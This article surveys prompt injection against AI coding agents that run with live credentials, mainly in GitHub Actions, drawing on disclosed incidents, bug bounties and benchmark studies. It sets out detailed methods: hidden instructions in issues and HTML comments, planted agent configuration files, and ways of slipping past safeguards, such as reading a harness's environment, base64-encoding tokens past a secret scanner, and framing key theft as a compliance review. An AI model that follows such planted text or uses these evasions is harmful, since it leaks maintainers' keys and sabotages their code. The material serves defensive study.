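# Prompt Injection Through Untrusted Text in Environments That Hold Live Credentials

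## What goes wrong when outside text and live credentials meet?

Prompt injection is an attack in which text supplied as data makes a language model follow the instructions of whoever wrote the text. It does most harm when the model works as an agent that can call tools, such as a shell, a file reader or a web service, and act on the results. Agents often run on machines that also hold live credentials, meaning tokens, passwords and keys that currently work. Anyone who can get text to such an agent has some chance of using those credentials without possessing them. The best documented setting is GitHub Actions, the automation service of the code-hosting site GitHub. It constantly receives outside text, meaning text from people with no authority over the system that reads it, because public software projects invite anyone to report bugs and propose changes.

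### A labelling agent

Suppose the maintainers of a public repository (a project's shared store of code and its history) no longer want to sort bug reports by hand. On GitHub, a bug report is an issue with a title and a body, and anybody with an account can usually open one. The maintainers want an agent to read each new issue and attach a label such as "bug" or "documentation". Labelling new issues is a common enough task that GitHub uses it to explain what its service is for. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a real example, adapted from the issue labeller in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

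To set this up, the maintainers write a workflow, which is a file of automated jobs. They also name the event that starts it, in this case someone opening an issue. A job is a set of steps that run in order on one machine, called the runner, which is usually a temporary virtual machine. Each step either runs a shell script or calls an action, a reusable component that someone else may have written. GitHub explains that the steps of a job can share data because they share the runner. A simple labeller needs one job with two steps. The agent picks a label in the first, and a short script attaches it in the second.

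The runner holds two credentials. One is the GITHUB_TOKEN, a temporary token that GitHub creates so that a job can act on the repository. It may be read-only or also allow writing, and attaching a label requires some write permission. The other is the model provider's API key, which the agent needs to call its model. The maintainers have stored that key as a secret, an encrypted value that GitHub releases to workflows that reference it by name. Other runners hold more credentials, and Microsoft lists cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and third-party keys among those a workflow may place there.

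When a stranger opens an issue, GitHub passes the workflow a record of the event. The record's entries, such as the issue's title and body, are called event fields. A workflow author inserts a field by writing a short expression in double curly brackets, which GitHub replaces with the field's text. In the Codex example, the maintainers' part of the prompt asks the agent to choose labels for the issue and answer in a set format. The stranger's title and body appear in the middle of these instructions. The harness is the ordinary software that builds the prompt and runs the agent's tool calls. It typically adds its own instructions and a description of the available tools, then sends everything to the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model processes.

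An agent that sorts GitHub issues handles nearly all of them without incident. But someone can open an issue that contains a plausible bug report, followed by a paragraph asking whatever agent reads it to look up the runner's settings and post them in a comment. If the agent complies, the model provider's key appears on a public page. The attacker only needs to be able to open an issue. Wang and colleagues assume in their threat model that GitHub, the runner, the model provider and the maintainers' accounts are all uncompromised, and that the attacker cannot touch workflow files or secrets.

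### Why the trigger decides whether secrets are present

An issue contains no code, so the workflow that handles it comes from the repository itself, and GitHub gives that workflow the permissions and secrets that the maintainers configured. A pull request, which proposes code changes to merge, needs more care. An outsider normally prepares it in a fork, a personal copy of the repository. GitHub has two main triggers for workflows that respond to pull requests, and their names are easy to confuse.

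Under `pull_request`, GitHub runs the workflow file as it would stand after the proposed merge, so a stranger's pull request can rewrite the workflow that examines it. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes the precautions for pull requests from forks: the token is read-only, the workflow receives no other secrets, and approval rules limit which runs may start. Even if a stranger rewrites the workflow to print every secret, it can't expose the ones it never received. RunsOn, a company that supplies runners, points out that pull requests from a branch of the same repository do get the usual secrets, because their authors already have write access. The administrator of a private repository can also choose to send secrets to runs from forks.

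Under `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the project's main (default) branch. Because the maintainers control that file, GitHub gives the workflow the repository's secrets and a token with write access. This is safe as long as the workflow runs only the maintainers' code. But developers often write workflows that download the fork's version of the project and run its tests, which lets a stranger's build script run with access to those secrets. GitHub calls this a "pwn request" and traces several compromises of widely used software to it.

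Agents make it harder to choose between the triggers, because an agent that depends on a hosted model usually needs a key, and a fork's run under `pull_request` has no key. A maintainer who wants automatic review of strangers' contributions therefore has a strong reason to switch to `pull_request_target`. After the switch, the agent reads the pull request's title, description and changed lines on a machine that holds secrets. A prompt injection can then succeed even if the workflow never runs the fork's code, because the agent only has to read the text.

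GitHub added restrictions on both points in 2026. In June it released a version of its checkout action, the component that downloads code onto the runner, that refuses the common pwn-request patterns by default (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announces a rule for public repositories, starting on that date, that allows the trigger only where a policy explicitly permits it. Both measures address code from forks, so neither protects the labelling workflow, which starts on an issue and downloads nothing from a fork.

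### Script injection and the Nx compromise

Outside text was a danger to workflows before they included models. In script injection, a program such as a shell interprets text supplied as data as if it were code. GitHub's *Script injections* advises developers to distrust event fields whose names end in words like "title", "body", "message", "email" or "ref", which an outsider may be able to fill in.

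GitHub inserts outside text into a script before the shell parses it. For example, a one-line script might print an issue's title, inserted through an expression. GitHub replaces the expression with the title and then passes the finished line to the shell, which treats certain characters as marking a command to execute. Nothing in that line marks which characters came from the maintainer and which from a stranger, so a stranger who puts the right characters in a title can make the shell run a command.

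The documentation for CodeQL, GitHub's code-scanning tool, recommends a small change to fix this. The workflow stores the title in an environment variable, and the script refers to that variable. The shell then parses a line that contains the variable's name instead of the title, and substitutes the value only after parsing. If the variable is in double quotes, its value remains a single string, whatever a stranger put in it.

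However, each additional parser needs its own fix. Security researchers at GitHub found a workflow in the repository of Azure CLI, Microsoft's command-line tool for its cloud, that did put the pull-request title in a variable. But a later command wrote text derived from the title into the file that GitHub Actions uses to set variables for later steps. An attacker could therefore set variables of their choice with a title that produced more than one line. Still, the file's format and the shell's grammar are both definite, so a programmer can work out which values are safe for each.

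The compromise of Nx in August 2025 began with an unprotected title of this kind. Nx is a build tool with about six million weekly installs from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reproduces the Nx team's advisory with a timeline. On 21 August the team merged a `pull_request_target` workflow that checked the format of pull-request titles and inserted each title directly into the command that printed it. Somebody pointed out the flaw on X that evening, and the team removed the workflow from the main branch the next afternoon, but copies survived on older branches. At the time, GitHub ran the version of such a workflow on the branch that a pull request targeted, and the team believes the attacker targeted an outdated branch. On 24 August the attacker opened a pull request with shell commands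 in its title.

The team had not seen how the flaw could expose a secret because the title check had no access to the npm publishing token. But the check did have a GITHUB_TOKEN with write access. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the company's postmortem, attributes that access to an old default, which GitHub changed to read-only in February 2023 for new repositories but not for existing ones. The attacker used the GITHUB_TOKEN to start the workflow that publishes Nx, running altered code that sent the npm token to an outside address. Two days later, malicious versions of Nx appeared on npm and stayed there for about four hours. They searched the machines of people who installed them for credentials, tried to use locally installed AI tools such as Claude and Gemini in the search, and uploaded what they found to public repositories. *s1ngularity* (2025), by the cloud security company Wiz, gives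 the same root cause, unsanitised titles combined with the `pull_request_target` trigger.

The attack used AI tools only at that last stage. The break-in required only a shell that parsed a title. Nx has since replaced its npm publishing tokens with a direct link between npm and its publishing workflow, and each release now needs manual approval. GitHub closed the route through old branches by tying `pull_request_target` to the default branch, as its *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) describes.

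### Why quoting does not help against prompt injection

The fix that would have protected Nx does little for the labelling agent. Its maintainers can put the issue's body in an environment variable and have the agent's step read the prompt from there. This protects the shell, but the agent still receives the same text.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Both come from mixing trusted and untrusted content. SQL injection can be dependably prevented because the database's command language has a grammar, which lets a program mark a value so that the database never parses it as a command. A language model applies no such grammar to its prompt. It responds to the meaning of the whole sequence, and Willison writes that it cannot "reliably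 distinguish the importance of instructions based on where they came from".

A maintainer can put the issue between markers and add an instruction that everything between them is data. Microsoft recommends such an instruction as one of several layers of defence, saying it makes the agent more predictable and stops simple attacks. But the markers and the instruction are only more text in the prompt, and the stranger's paragraph can still influence what the model does next. Wang and colleagues similarly note that a script injection needs syntactic control over an interpreter, whereas an injection into an agent needs only semantic influence. A program can neutralise the listed characters that are dangerous in a shell, but the danger to an agent lies in the meaning of the text, which an attacker can phrase in any number of ways.

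A model does not respond identically every time, so a malicious issue that fails on one run may succeed on another, and the attacker can reword a failed attempt and open a new issue. Developers also train models to give less weight to instructions that arrive inside data, which lowers the success rate, but not to zero. Willison is scornful of filtering products that advertise a 95 per cent catch rate, which he calls a failing grade by the standards of web security. That seems fair for a public repository, where anybody can keep trying, but less obviously so for an agent that a stranger can reach only once, or only by spending money or effort.

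Willison also separates prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its vendor has forbidden. He thinks developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss both as merely embarrassing for the vendor. In the labelling example, the attack exposes the maintainers' key and does little harm to the vendor.

### The agent as a confused deputy

Computer security has an older term, "confused deputy", for a program like the labelling agent that uses its own authority to do something for a person who has no right to do it. The stranger who opened the issue cannot read the repository's secrets or post under the workflow's name, but the agent may be able to do both. When the agent acts on the stranger's paragraph, GitHub receives a request with a valid token and correctly carries it out, because the workflow has that permission. The token does not record who prompted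 the request. Wang and colleagues include this use of authority in their definition, in which outside text influences what happens "under the workflow's authority".

The same description fits the title check at Nx. The team had restricted the publishing workflow to its own members and required two-factor authentication for their accounts. Neither precaution itself failed, but the request to publish came from a workflow that ran inside the repository with a valid GitHub token.

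Of the two deputies, the Nx script is easier for its owner to fix than the agent. Nx could have removed the confusion by changing a line of the script, and the title check would still have worked. An agent is useful because it acts on ordinary language, so it is hard to remove the weakness without making the agent less useful. Its owner can more easily limit the agent's authority and what it can do with what it reads.

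### The lethal trifecta

The damage a successful injection can do depends on what else the agent can reach. In June 2025 Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instructions to read a secret and send it out. People can easily end up with this combination because a single tool may provide more than one of the three. For example, an agent that reads its owner's email has access to private data and is exposed to untrusted content, since anyone can email the owner.

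The labeller combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, because the provider's key sits on the runner, the issue comes from a stranger, and the agent can post comments. Suppose first that the maintainers remove the private data. They could route the agent's requests through a separate service that adds the key outside the runner. They could also limit the agent's token to reading the repository, which is already public, and have a separate job attach the label. The agent may still follow the hostile paragraph's instructions, but it would have no secrets to leak, and the stranger could cause a wrong label at most.

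Removing the untrusted content would mean running the agent only on issues that the maintainers write themselves, which is safe but defeats the purpose. As a compromise, a maintainer could start each run by hand. This gives someone a chance to spot a suspicious issue, but once the run starts, the agent still reads a stranger's text while it has access to the key.

Developers can also close the outward channel. If the agent has no web access, cannot comment, and can return only one label from a fixed list, with an ordinary script discarding any other answer, it may well read the key but cannot send it out. According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed reported attacks on their products by closing the outward channel. Finding every route is difficult. A web request can carry a secret, and so can the address of an image that the agent loads or a link that it persuades a user to click. Microsoft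 also lists issue comments and, under some settings, the workflow run log.

Willison's three conditions describe theft, but an agent can do damage without stealing anything. An agent with a write token and no private data can still change files or close issues at a stranger's request, which is why the related Agents Rule of Two includes changing the state of a system alongside communicating outward. The Nx title check had no access to stored secrets, so it would have looked fairly harmless to anyone who counted only those, but its token could start a workflow that did have access to them.

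## How does outside text reach the agent, and who can send it?

The labelling agent reads strangers' text because its maintainers put that text in the prompt. Agents also read text they look up while working, text that web pages hide from human readers, and instruction files that come with pull requests. Who can exploit each route depends on who can supply the text and who can start the agent.

### Event fields in the prompt

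Outside text reaches the agent most directly through an expression written into the prompt itself. Willison (2026) describes a workflow that Cline, a coding agent with a public repository, had in early 2026. It ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whenever any user opened an issue. The prompt included the issue's title through such an expression, and the agent could use a shell, so a title alone could make it run commands. A workflow author can also let in more text than intended, because one expression can insert the whole event record into the prompt as text, including every field that a stranger filled in.

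Wang and colleagues confirmed 496 exploitable cases in 13,392 workflows that use AI actions. The outside text came from an issue's title or body in 429 of them (86.5 per cent), from a pull request's title or description in 50, from comments or reviews in 24, and from branch names or commit data in 18. Some cases had more than one source.

Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts in public repositories against agents from several vendors. In one attempt, someone opened an issue on a fork of a large documentation project, disguised it as a feature request, and listed which of the agent's tools to use, in order. The agent found the right file and added hidden code that would have stolen visitors' session tokens if a maintainer had merged the change. Microsoft believes the person was using the fork to test attacks.

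An event field can also reach the prompt through an environment variable or a file. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu et al., 2026) traces an example in the repository of run-gemini-cli, Google's action for running its Gemini agent. One step copied a stranger's comment into a variable and checked that it began with the agent's name. The workflow then passed the comment to a second workflow, which placed it in a prompt template under a heading for user input, with a warning that the text was untrusted. The researchers still got the agent to leak a credential, and Google fixed the flaw after they reported it.

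This longer route is harder for a maintainer to notice, because the template contains only a variable's name and the stranger's text enters that variable in another file. In just over half of the cases Wang and colleagues confirmed, the path from the event field to the point of harm had six or more stages, such as variables, outputs and lines of script.

### Text the agent fetches itself

Wang and colleagues advise maintainers to leave the issue's text out of the prompt. The workflow passes only the issue number, and the agent retrieves the text with a command that can do little else. This keeps a stranger's words out of the maintainers' instructions, but the agent still reads them as the result of a tool call.

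Anthropic's repository for Claude Code used this arrangement. Its workflow gave the agent the repository's name and the issue number, and told it to fetch the details. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes an issue whose body imitated an error message. Claude treated the message as a failed read and tried to recover by following the steps in it. Passing a number may make some attacks harder, but the agent still reads outside text.

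A coding agent fetches much more than issues. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists a project's README, source files, skill files (prompt templates), and the output of any command the agent runs. An instruction can be in a code comment or in a test program's output. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that spreads injections through a library's source code, targeting agents asked to check the library for security problems. The attack requires only that the agent be Claude Code or Codex running in a standard automatic mode. The library's author sends the injections and may have no contact with the person running the agent.

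### Text that people cannot see

GitHub shows an issue as a formatted page, but an agent usually receives the underlying source, which can contain text the page doesn't show. Browsers do not display HTML comments, for example, and Microsoft found an injection inside one in a public repository. Fendley and colleagues also list collapsed sections and zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, as ways to hide text. Anthropic's action strips HTML comments and invisible characters before Claude reads the text, although attackers may find hiding methods that it misses.

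Hiding an instruction helps the attacker when a person looks at the text before the agent runs, but it does not make the model more likely to follow the instruction. If a workflow starts automatically, nobody looks at the text beforehand, so hiding the instruction mainly delays discovery.

### Agent configuration files

Developers often use agent configuration files, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, to tell an agent how their project works, for example which tests to run or which style to follow. The harness loads these files as instructions from the project's owner. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the main folder of 6,006 out of 22,854 popular and active repositories (26.3 per cent).

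Harnesses load these files in different ways. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Codex joins every AGENTS.md from the project's top folder down to its current folder. Gemini's harness loads project files only from folders marked as trusted. Hermes scans each file for signs of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds any. Claude Code sends CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message after the system prompt (the standing instructions), and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that Claude may not always follow it. If a project has no CLAUDE.md, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md by default, so one file can instruct agents from two vendors.

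The danger comes from pull requests. A stranger can add or change a configuration file in a fork and propose the change. If the workflow then downloads the proposed version for an agent to review, the stranger's file ends up in the folder where the harness reads the owner's instructions. The harness loads the file before the review starts, so the agent takes guidance from the submitter on how to review the contribution.

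### GitInject

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this route adds. For each test, its software creates a temporary public repository, installs a real workflow with its secrets, and opens an issue or pull request that contains the attack. It waits for GitHub to finish running the workflow, checks the outcome and deletes the repository. The results therefore reflect the actual permission rules on GitHub and restrictions on the runner, whereas earlier test suites simulated the agent's tools.

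The team tried eleven attacks on workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Six of the attacks use configuration files. Claude, Codex and Gemini are each the target of two of these, one meant to steal a credential and the other to skew a code review. The other five attacks put text in an issue or pull request. Two of them try to steal a token, one through an issue and one through a pull request. The other three try to skew a review, list the owner's private repositories, and run up the owner's bill with the model provider. The team ran each attack five times against each model it tested, and every provider's workflow failed to stop at least one attack that the team rated as high severity.

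In the skewed reviews, a pull request added a security module with a flaw in how it compared secret tokens, under a comment describing the comparison as safe. According to the configuration file, another team handled such comparisons. Claude did not report the flaw, although it had done so in a run without the file. A language model judged whether each review had missed the flaw, and the research team checked all of its verdicts by hand. For attacks that leave a trace, such as a token in a public comment, a program looked for the trace through GitHub's interface.

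The table gives the number of attacks that succeeded against each model, excluding the attack on the owner's bill. The GPT models faced fewer text attacks because the Codex workflow handles only pull requests.

| Model | Issue or pull-request text | Configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
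| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every attack in ordinary text, but seven complied with attacks in both configuration files. To check that the route made the difference, the team delivered the same payload both ways with the same model and workflow. In fourteen comparisons across those seven models, the file succeeded where the text failed in ten, and both succeeded in the other four. For example, all three Gemini models followed an instruction to reveal their provider's key every time it was in GEMINI.md, but never when it was in a pull request's description.

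The figure of ten in fourteen excludes Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which resisted both routes. With them, it is ten in eighteen. Isbarov and colleagues argue that once a harness has loaded a stranger's file, the model cannot tell it from one the owner wrote. Since two models resisted, a model can apparently still refuse, perhaps because of what the file asks. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the test, complied with both files, so newer models did not consistently do better. Opus 4.7 also complied, in all five runs, with the attack that runs up the owner's bill. That attack only asks the model to keep working and write at length, which may look less suspicious than a request for a key.

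Every attack on GitHub either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five, but five runs are too few to estimate an attack's success rate precisely. An attack that works one time in five would still fail all five runs about a third of the time. The team uses 95 per cent Wilson intervals, a standard way of bounding a rate from a small sample. If an attack fails in all *n* runs, the upper bound on its success rate is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96. For five failures in five runs, the upper bound is 43.4 per cent, and by symmetry the lower bound for five successes is 56.6 per cent.

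The difference between the routes is better supported than the individual rates. For each route, the team had a model reword each of two payloads ten times, then tried each version once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version in a configuration file succeeded, and every version in a pull request's description failed. The original results are therefore unlikely to have depended on particular wording, at least for that model. The nine models do not include later ones such as Claude Opus 5.5.

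Isbarov and colleagues also tried two Claude Code attacks on GitLab, another code-hosting service, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Attacks through configuration files succeeded in all five runs on each site. Attacks through ordinary text failed every time on GitLab, as they had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face they stole the token in all five runs and skewed the review in one. The team suggests that the Hugging Face agent may not separate a user's text from the owner's instructions, but did not test this. The team wrote both workflows itself, so the results do not cover the agents that GitLab and Hugging Face provide.

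The workflow trigger affects who could carry out these attacks. The team switched the Gemini workflow from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target` so that runs from forks would have the provider's key. It left the Claude and Codex workflows on `pull_request`, so an outsider could repeat those results only where the maintainers supply a key another way. Under `pull_request_target`, the checkout action GitHub released in June 2026 should keep a fork's configuration file off the runner by default.

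### Direct and indirect triggering

Outside text has no effect until someone starts an agent that reads it. Fendley and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In direct triggering, a stranger's ordinary action, such as opening an issue, both supplies the text and starts the agent. In indirect triggering, an authorised person starts the agent on text that a stranger supplied. Counting both, they identified 4,174 out of 112,568 GitHub workflows that an attacker could hijack.

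Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) demonstrates indirect prompt injection with GitHub's Copilot agent. A stranger files an issue that contains hidden instructions. The attack starts only when a maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot, which then inserts a backdoor into the project's software. The maintainer could in principle notice the instructions before assigning the issue, so an attacker would want to hide them.

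An attacker can also change the text after the maintainer has read it, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes one in which the attacker opened a legitimate issue, waited for a maintainer to assign it to Copilot, and immediately replaced the text. The attacker could then restore the original wording and delete the record of the edit.

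One remedy is to ignore anything added or edited after the agent was triggered. Anthropic added this rule to its action after RyotaK showed that an attacker with a stolen token could alter a trusted user's issue before Claude fetched it. But the rule works only if the action can determine when it was triggered. In *How a Triage User Injects into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, Jha reports a bypass that Anthropic confirmed in August 2026.

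In Jha's scenario, a maintainer starts the agent by labelling an issue. A collaborator with GitHub's triage role, which allows commenting and labelling but not writing code, then posts a comment, removes the label and puts it back. The action checked the permissions of the maintainer who had started the run, but it took the starting time from the newest event with that label, which was now the collaborator's. This moved the cut-off for comments forward, so the late comment entered the prompt. In a local reproduction, Claude copied a value from the comment into a file and pushed it to the repository, because the maintainer's task was to record the latest such value.

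The comment contained no hostile instruction, so even a model perfectly resistant to prompt injection might have done the same. The maintainer's approval allowed the run to start but did not lock the text the agent would read. Jha had seen no confirmed fix by 24 August.

### Who can start the agent

A guard is a check that stops an unauthorised person from triggering an agent or a later step. An action can provide one, for example by accepting only users with write access, or the workflow's author can add a condition. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 actions listed or described as AI-assisted and found that only 21 let a workflow author restrict who may call them. The total is somewhat inflated, since 301 of the actions turned out not to use a language model. Even among the ten most widely used actions, only Anthropic's Claude Code action and OpenAI's Codex action had such a check.

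Those two are popular enough to raise the share of workflows with protection. Wang and colleagues found 881 workflows in which outside text could reach an agent or a later script, and 362 of these (41.1 per cent) had an effective guard. The action alone provided the guard in 306 of them, the workflow's own conditions alone in 27, and both in 29. Workflow authors seldom add their own guard, so protection depends largely on the action's defaults.

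Workflow authors can also turn off a default limit on who can trigger the agent. The Codex labeller accepts every user because its purpose is to label strangers' issues. Anthropic's official example for sorting issues also accepted every user, and many repositories copied it. Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky and advised using it only with very limited permissions. RyotaK argues that even a labelling workflow holds the model provider's key, and that permission to write to issues lets an attacker edit other people's issues.

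A check may also admit people its author meant to exclude. The default check in Anthropic's action let through any GitHub App, a kind of automated account, on the assumption that a repository's administrators had installed it. But anyone can create an app, install it on their own repository and use it to open an issue on any public repository. In one of the action's two modes, opening an issue this way was enough to start the agent. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

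GitHub's rules sometimes block an attack that looks possible from the workflow file. Isbarov and colleagues tested a workflow in which Claude reads the log of a failed test and tries to repair the code. A pull request could add a test whose failure message contained instructions, and Claude followed them in all five runs when the pull request came from the repository owner's account. The job never started when the pull request came from an outsider's fork, because the workflow required a field identifying the pull request behind the failed test, and GitHub leaves that field empty for forks.

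### Developers' own machines

An agent on a developer's laptop has no workflow file or public trigger, but it can often reach more credentials than a runner can. In June 2026, Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) demonstrated an attack on such a machine. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) starts with a developer who downloads an unfamiliar project and asks Claude Code to get it running.

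The project's setup notes look ordinary. Claude installs the components and tries to use the program, which stops with an error message that gives the command the user must first run to initialise it. Claude runs the command, as a person probably would. This starts a script that looks up a setting in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names and addresses, and executes whatever comes back. The attacker controls that entry and has filled it with a command that connects the machine to the attacker's server. The attacker can then operate the machine as the developer, with access to any keys and tokens in the developer's environment.

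The harmful command is never in the repository, so reviewers and scanners cannot find it there, and the attacker can replace it at any time without changing the project. The script visibly executes text from an outside source, which is a warning sign, but Claude did not stop when it encountered this. Anyone who can get a developer to open the project can carry out the attack, for example by linking to it in a job advertisement or a tutorial.

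This is a single demonstration, and Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate. It is also a borderline case of prompt injection, because the attack would have worked on a person who followed the same setup notes by hand. With an agent, however, the developer may never see the notes, the error or the script. 0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will actually execute, as Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* also reports. For this attack, the agent would have to show the contents of the script and whatever it fetches.

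## How does a misled agent expose a credential?

To expose a credential, an agent that follows a stranger's instructions must find one on the runner, read it with a tool that the harness permits, and put it somewhere the attacker can look. Vendors have built defences at each step. Between December 2025 and November 2026, several groups of researchers got past them, mostly by using tools and outputs that the agent needed for its normal work.

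### Where credentials lie on a runner

Many credentials on a runner are in a process's environment, the set of named values a program receives when it starts. A workflow usually passes the model provider's key to the agent this way, often along with a GITHUB_TOKEN. When one program starts another, the new program normally gets a copy of the whole environment. So if the harness runs a shell command for the agent, the shell receives the provider's key, which it doesn't need.

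Some harnesses therefore remove sensitive values from the shell's environment before starting it. The key stays in the harness's own environment, because the harness needs it to call the model. Linux presents each running process's environment as a kind of file, which other processes belonging to the same user can normally read, so the shell can still get the key from the harness's environment. To prevent this, a developer has to hide the harness process from the shell, for example with a sandbox that has its own list of processes, or keep the key off the machine.

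Git, the program that tracks changes to code, may also hold a token, because it needs one to download from a private repository or upload changes. Clawdbytes (2026) reports that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found Codex putting a GitHub token into the address from which Git fetched the code. GitHub's own checkout action by default leaves a token in a file for later Git commands, and any tool that can read the file can read the token. Older versions use the repository's settings file, and newer ones use a temporary file.

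Workflows and developers leave credentials in many other files. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* lists the places that one piece of credential-stealing malware searched in November 2026, including private key files, settings for cloud and container tools, and shell histories, which record typed commands.

An agent may need little help to find credentials. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes a test in which the security company GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated repository. An agent built for security testing found eight of them in every run where it investigated. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its prompt asked only for a general security assessment. A labelling agent has less reason to search for credentials, but text written by a stranger can give it a reason.

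### PromptPwnd

In December 2025 the security company Aikido published Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, one of the first demonstrations of this kind of theft on GitHub Actions. It describes an attack on the workflow that sorted new issues for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The workflow's runner held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud access token, and a GITHUB_TOKEN that could write to issues and pull requests.

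Google had restricted the agent to four shell commands, one that prints text and three that view, comment on or edit an issue. It had also passed the issue's title and body through environment variables, which does not stop prompt injection. Daelman submitted an issue in which he reported a broken login button and then imitated an extra section of the agent's configuration file. The section contained an instruction to rewrite the issue's body to include the Gemini key and the GitHub token. The agent did this with the permitted editing command, and the values appeared in the issue.

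The list of permitted commands did not protect the key because one of the commands could publish text. The model did not necessarily have to read the key first, because a shell command can refer to a variable by name and the shell fills in the value.

Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Aikido says at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with the same pattern, but that only some workflows have a confirmed way to exploit them. Aikido sells a scanner for such defects, so it stands to gain if they appear common.

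Other vendors' agents had safer defaults. Codex became vulnerable only if a workflow author both opened it to all users and weakened a separate safety setting, while Claude's action became vulnerable after the first change alone. Aikido found that once strangers could start Claude's action, they could almost always get a privileged GitHub token, even if Claude fetched the issue itself.

### Comment and Control

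On 15 April 2026 Aonan Guan, a security researcher, disclosed attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. He had worked on two of them with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. He called the method Comment and Control, a pun on "command and control", the server from which an attacker normally directs malware. GitHub carried both his instructions and the stolen data, so he needed no such server. The larger study by Fendley and colleagues, on which Liu also worked, has the same name. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's post.

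Guan also targeted Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's action that checks pull requests for security flaws. The action inserted the pull request's title into the prompt and ran Claude with unrestricted tools and access to the full environment. Guan's title led Claude to list the running processes and their environments. The action then posted the output, including the provider's key and the GitHub token, as a security finding in a comment on the pull request. The same text appeared in the workflow's log, where a maintainer would be less likely to notice it.

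Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws, and paid Guan $100. It told him that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked the command he had used and added security warnings to the documentation. Guan objected that other commands can read the same information, and that a harness should list what an agent may use rather than what it may not.

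In the attack on Google's Gemini action, an issue and its comments contained a fake section of instructions, and the agent posted its own API key in a public comment. Google paid $1,337.

GitHub's Copilot agent was a harder target, because GitHub had added three defences that do not depend on the model:

- The harness removed sensitive variables from the shell's environment.
- A scanner checked each commit for secrets before the agent could upload it.
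- A firewall limited the sites to which the agent could connect.

Guan hid his instructions in an HTML comment inside an issue that a maintainer would assign to Copilot. Copilot's shell held no credentials, but the agent could use it to read the environments of the parent process and of a helper process that gave the agent access to outside tools. The agent encoded what it read in base64 and put the file in a pull request. The scanner did not recognise the encoded tokens, and the firewall allowed the upload because Copilot delivers all its work to GitHub. Guan downloaded the file, decoded it and found four credentials from the helper process.

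GitHub first closed Guan's report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. He replied with the filtering code from Copilot's harness, which showed that GitHub had tried to prevent this exposure. GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and described the exposure as a "previously identified architectural limitation" that it was looking for ways to restrict. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* notes that GitHub's March 2026 security roadmap already included a firewall for outgoing traffic from Actions and narrower scopes for secrets.

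The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* criticises all three companies (Microsoft owns GitHub) for publishing no advisory on these flaws. A maintainer who had pinned a workflow to an older version of an action would have had no notice that that version was unsafe.

### Claude Code's file-reading tool

Claude Code Action, Anthropic's main GitHub action, had stronger defences than Anthropic's security reviewer. When a workflow let people without write access start the agent, the harness automatically removed secrets from the environment of any shell it started. It could also run the shell in Bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox that restricts what a process can see. Microsoft found that the action's file-reading tool, Read, had neither protection.

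The difference comes from how the harness runs the two tools. A shell is a separate program, so the harness can start it in a sandbox with a reduced environment. Read is a function inside the harness, so it runs in the process that holds the provider's key. In Microsoft's laboratory test, an injected instruction led Claude to use Read on the file where Linux exposes that process's environment, including the key.

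Microsoft expected Claude to refuse to print anything that was obviously a key, so it wrote a prompt that presented the task as a compliance review and told Claude to leave off the first few characters, which are the same in all such keys. The shortened value no longer matched the pattern that GitHub's secret scanner looks for, so the scanner missed it too. An attacker could then recover the key by putting the missing characters back.

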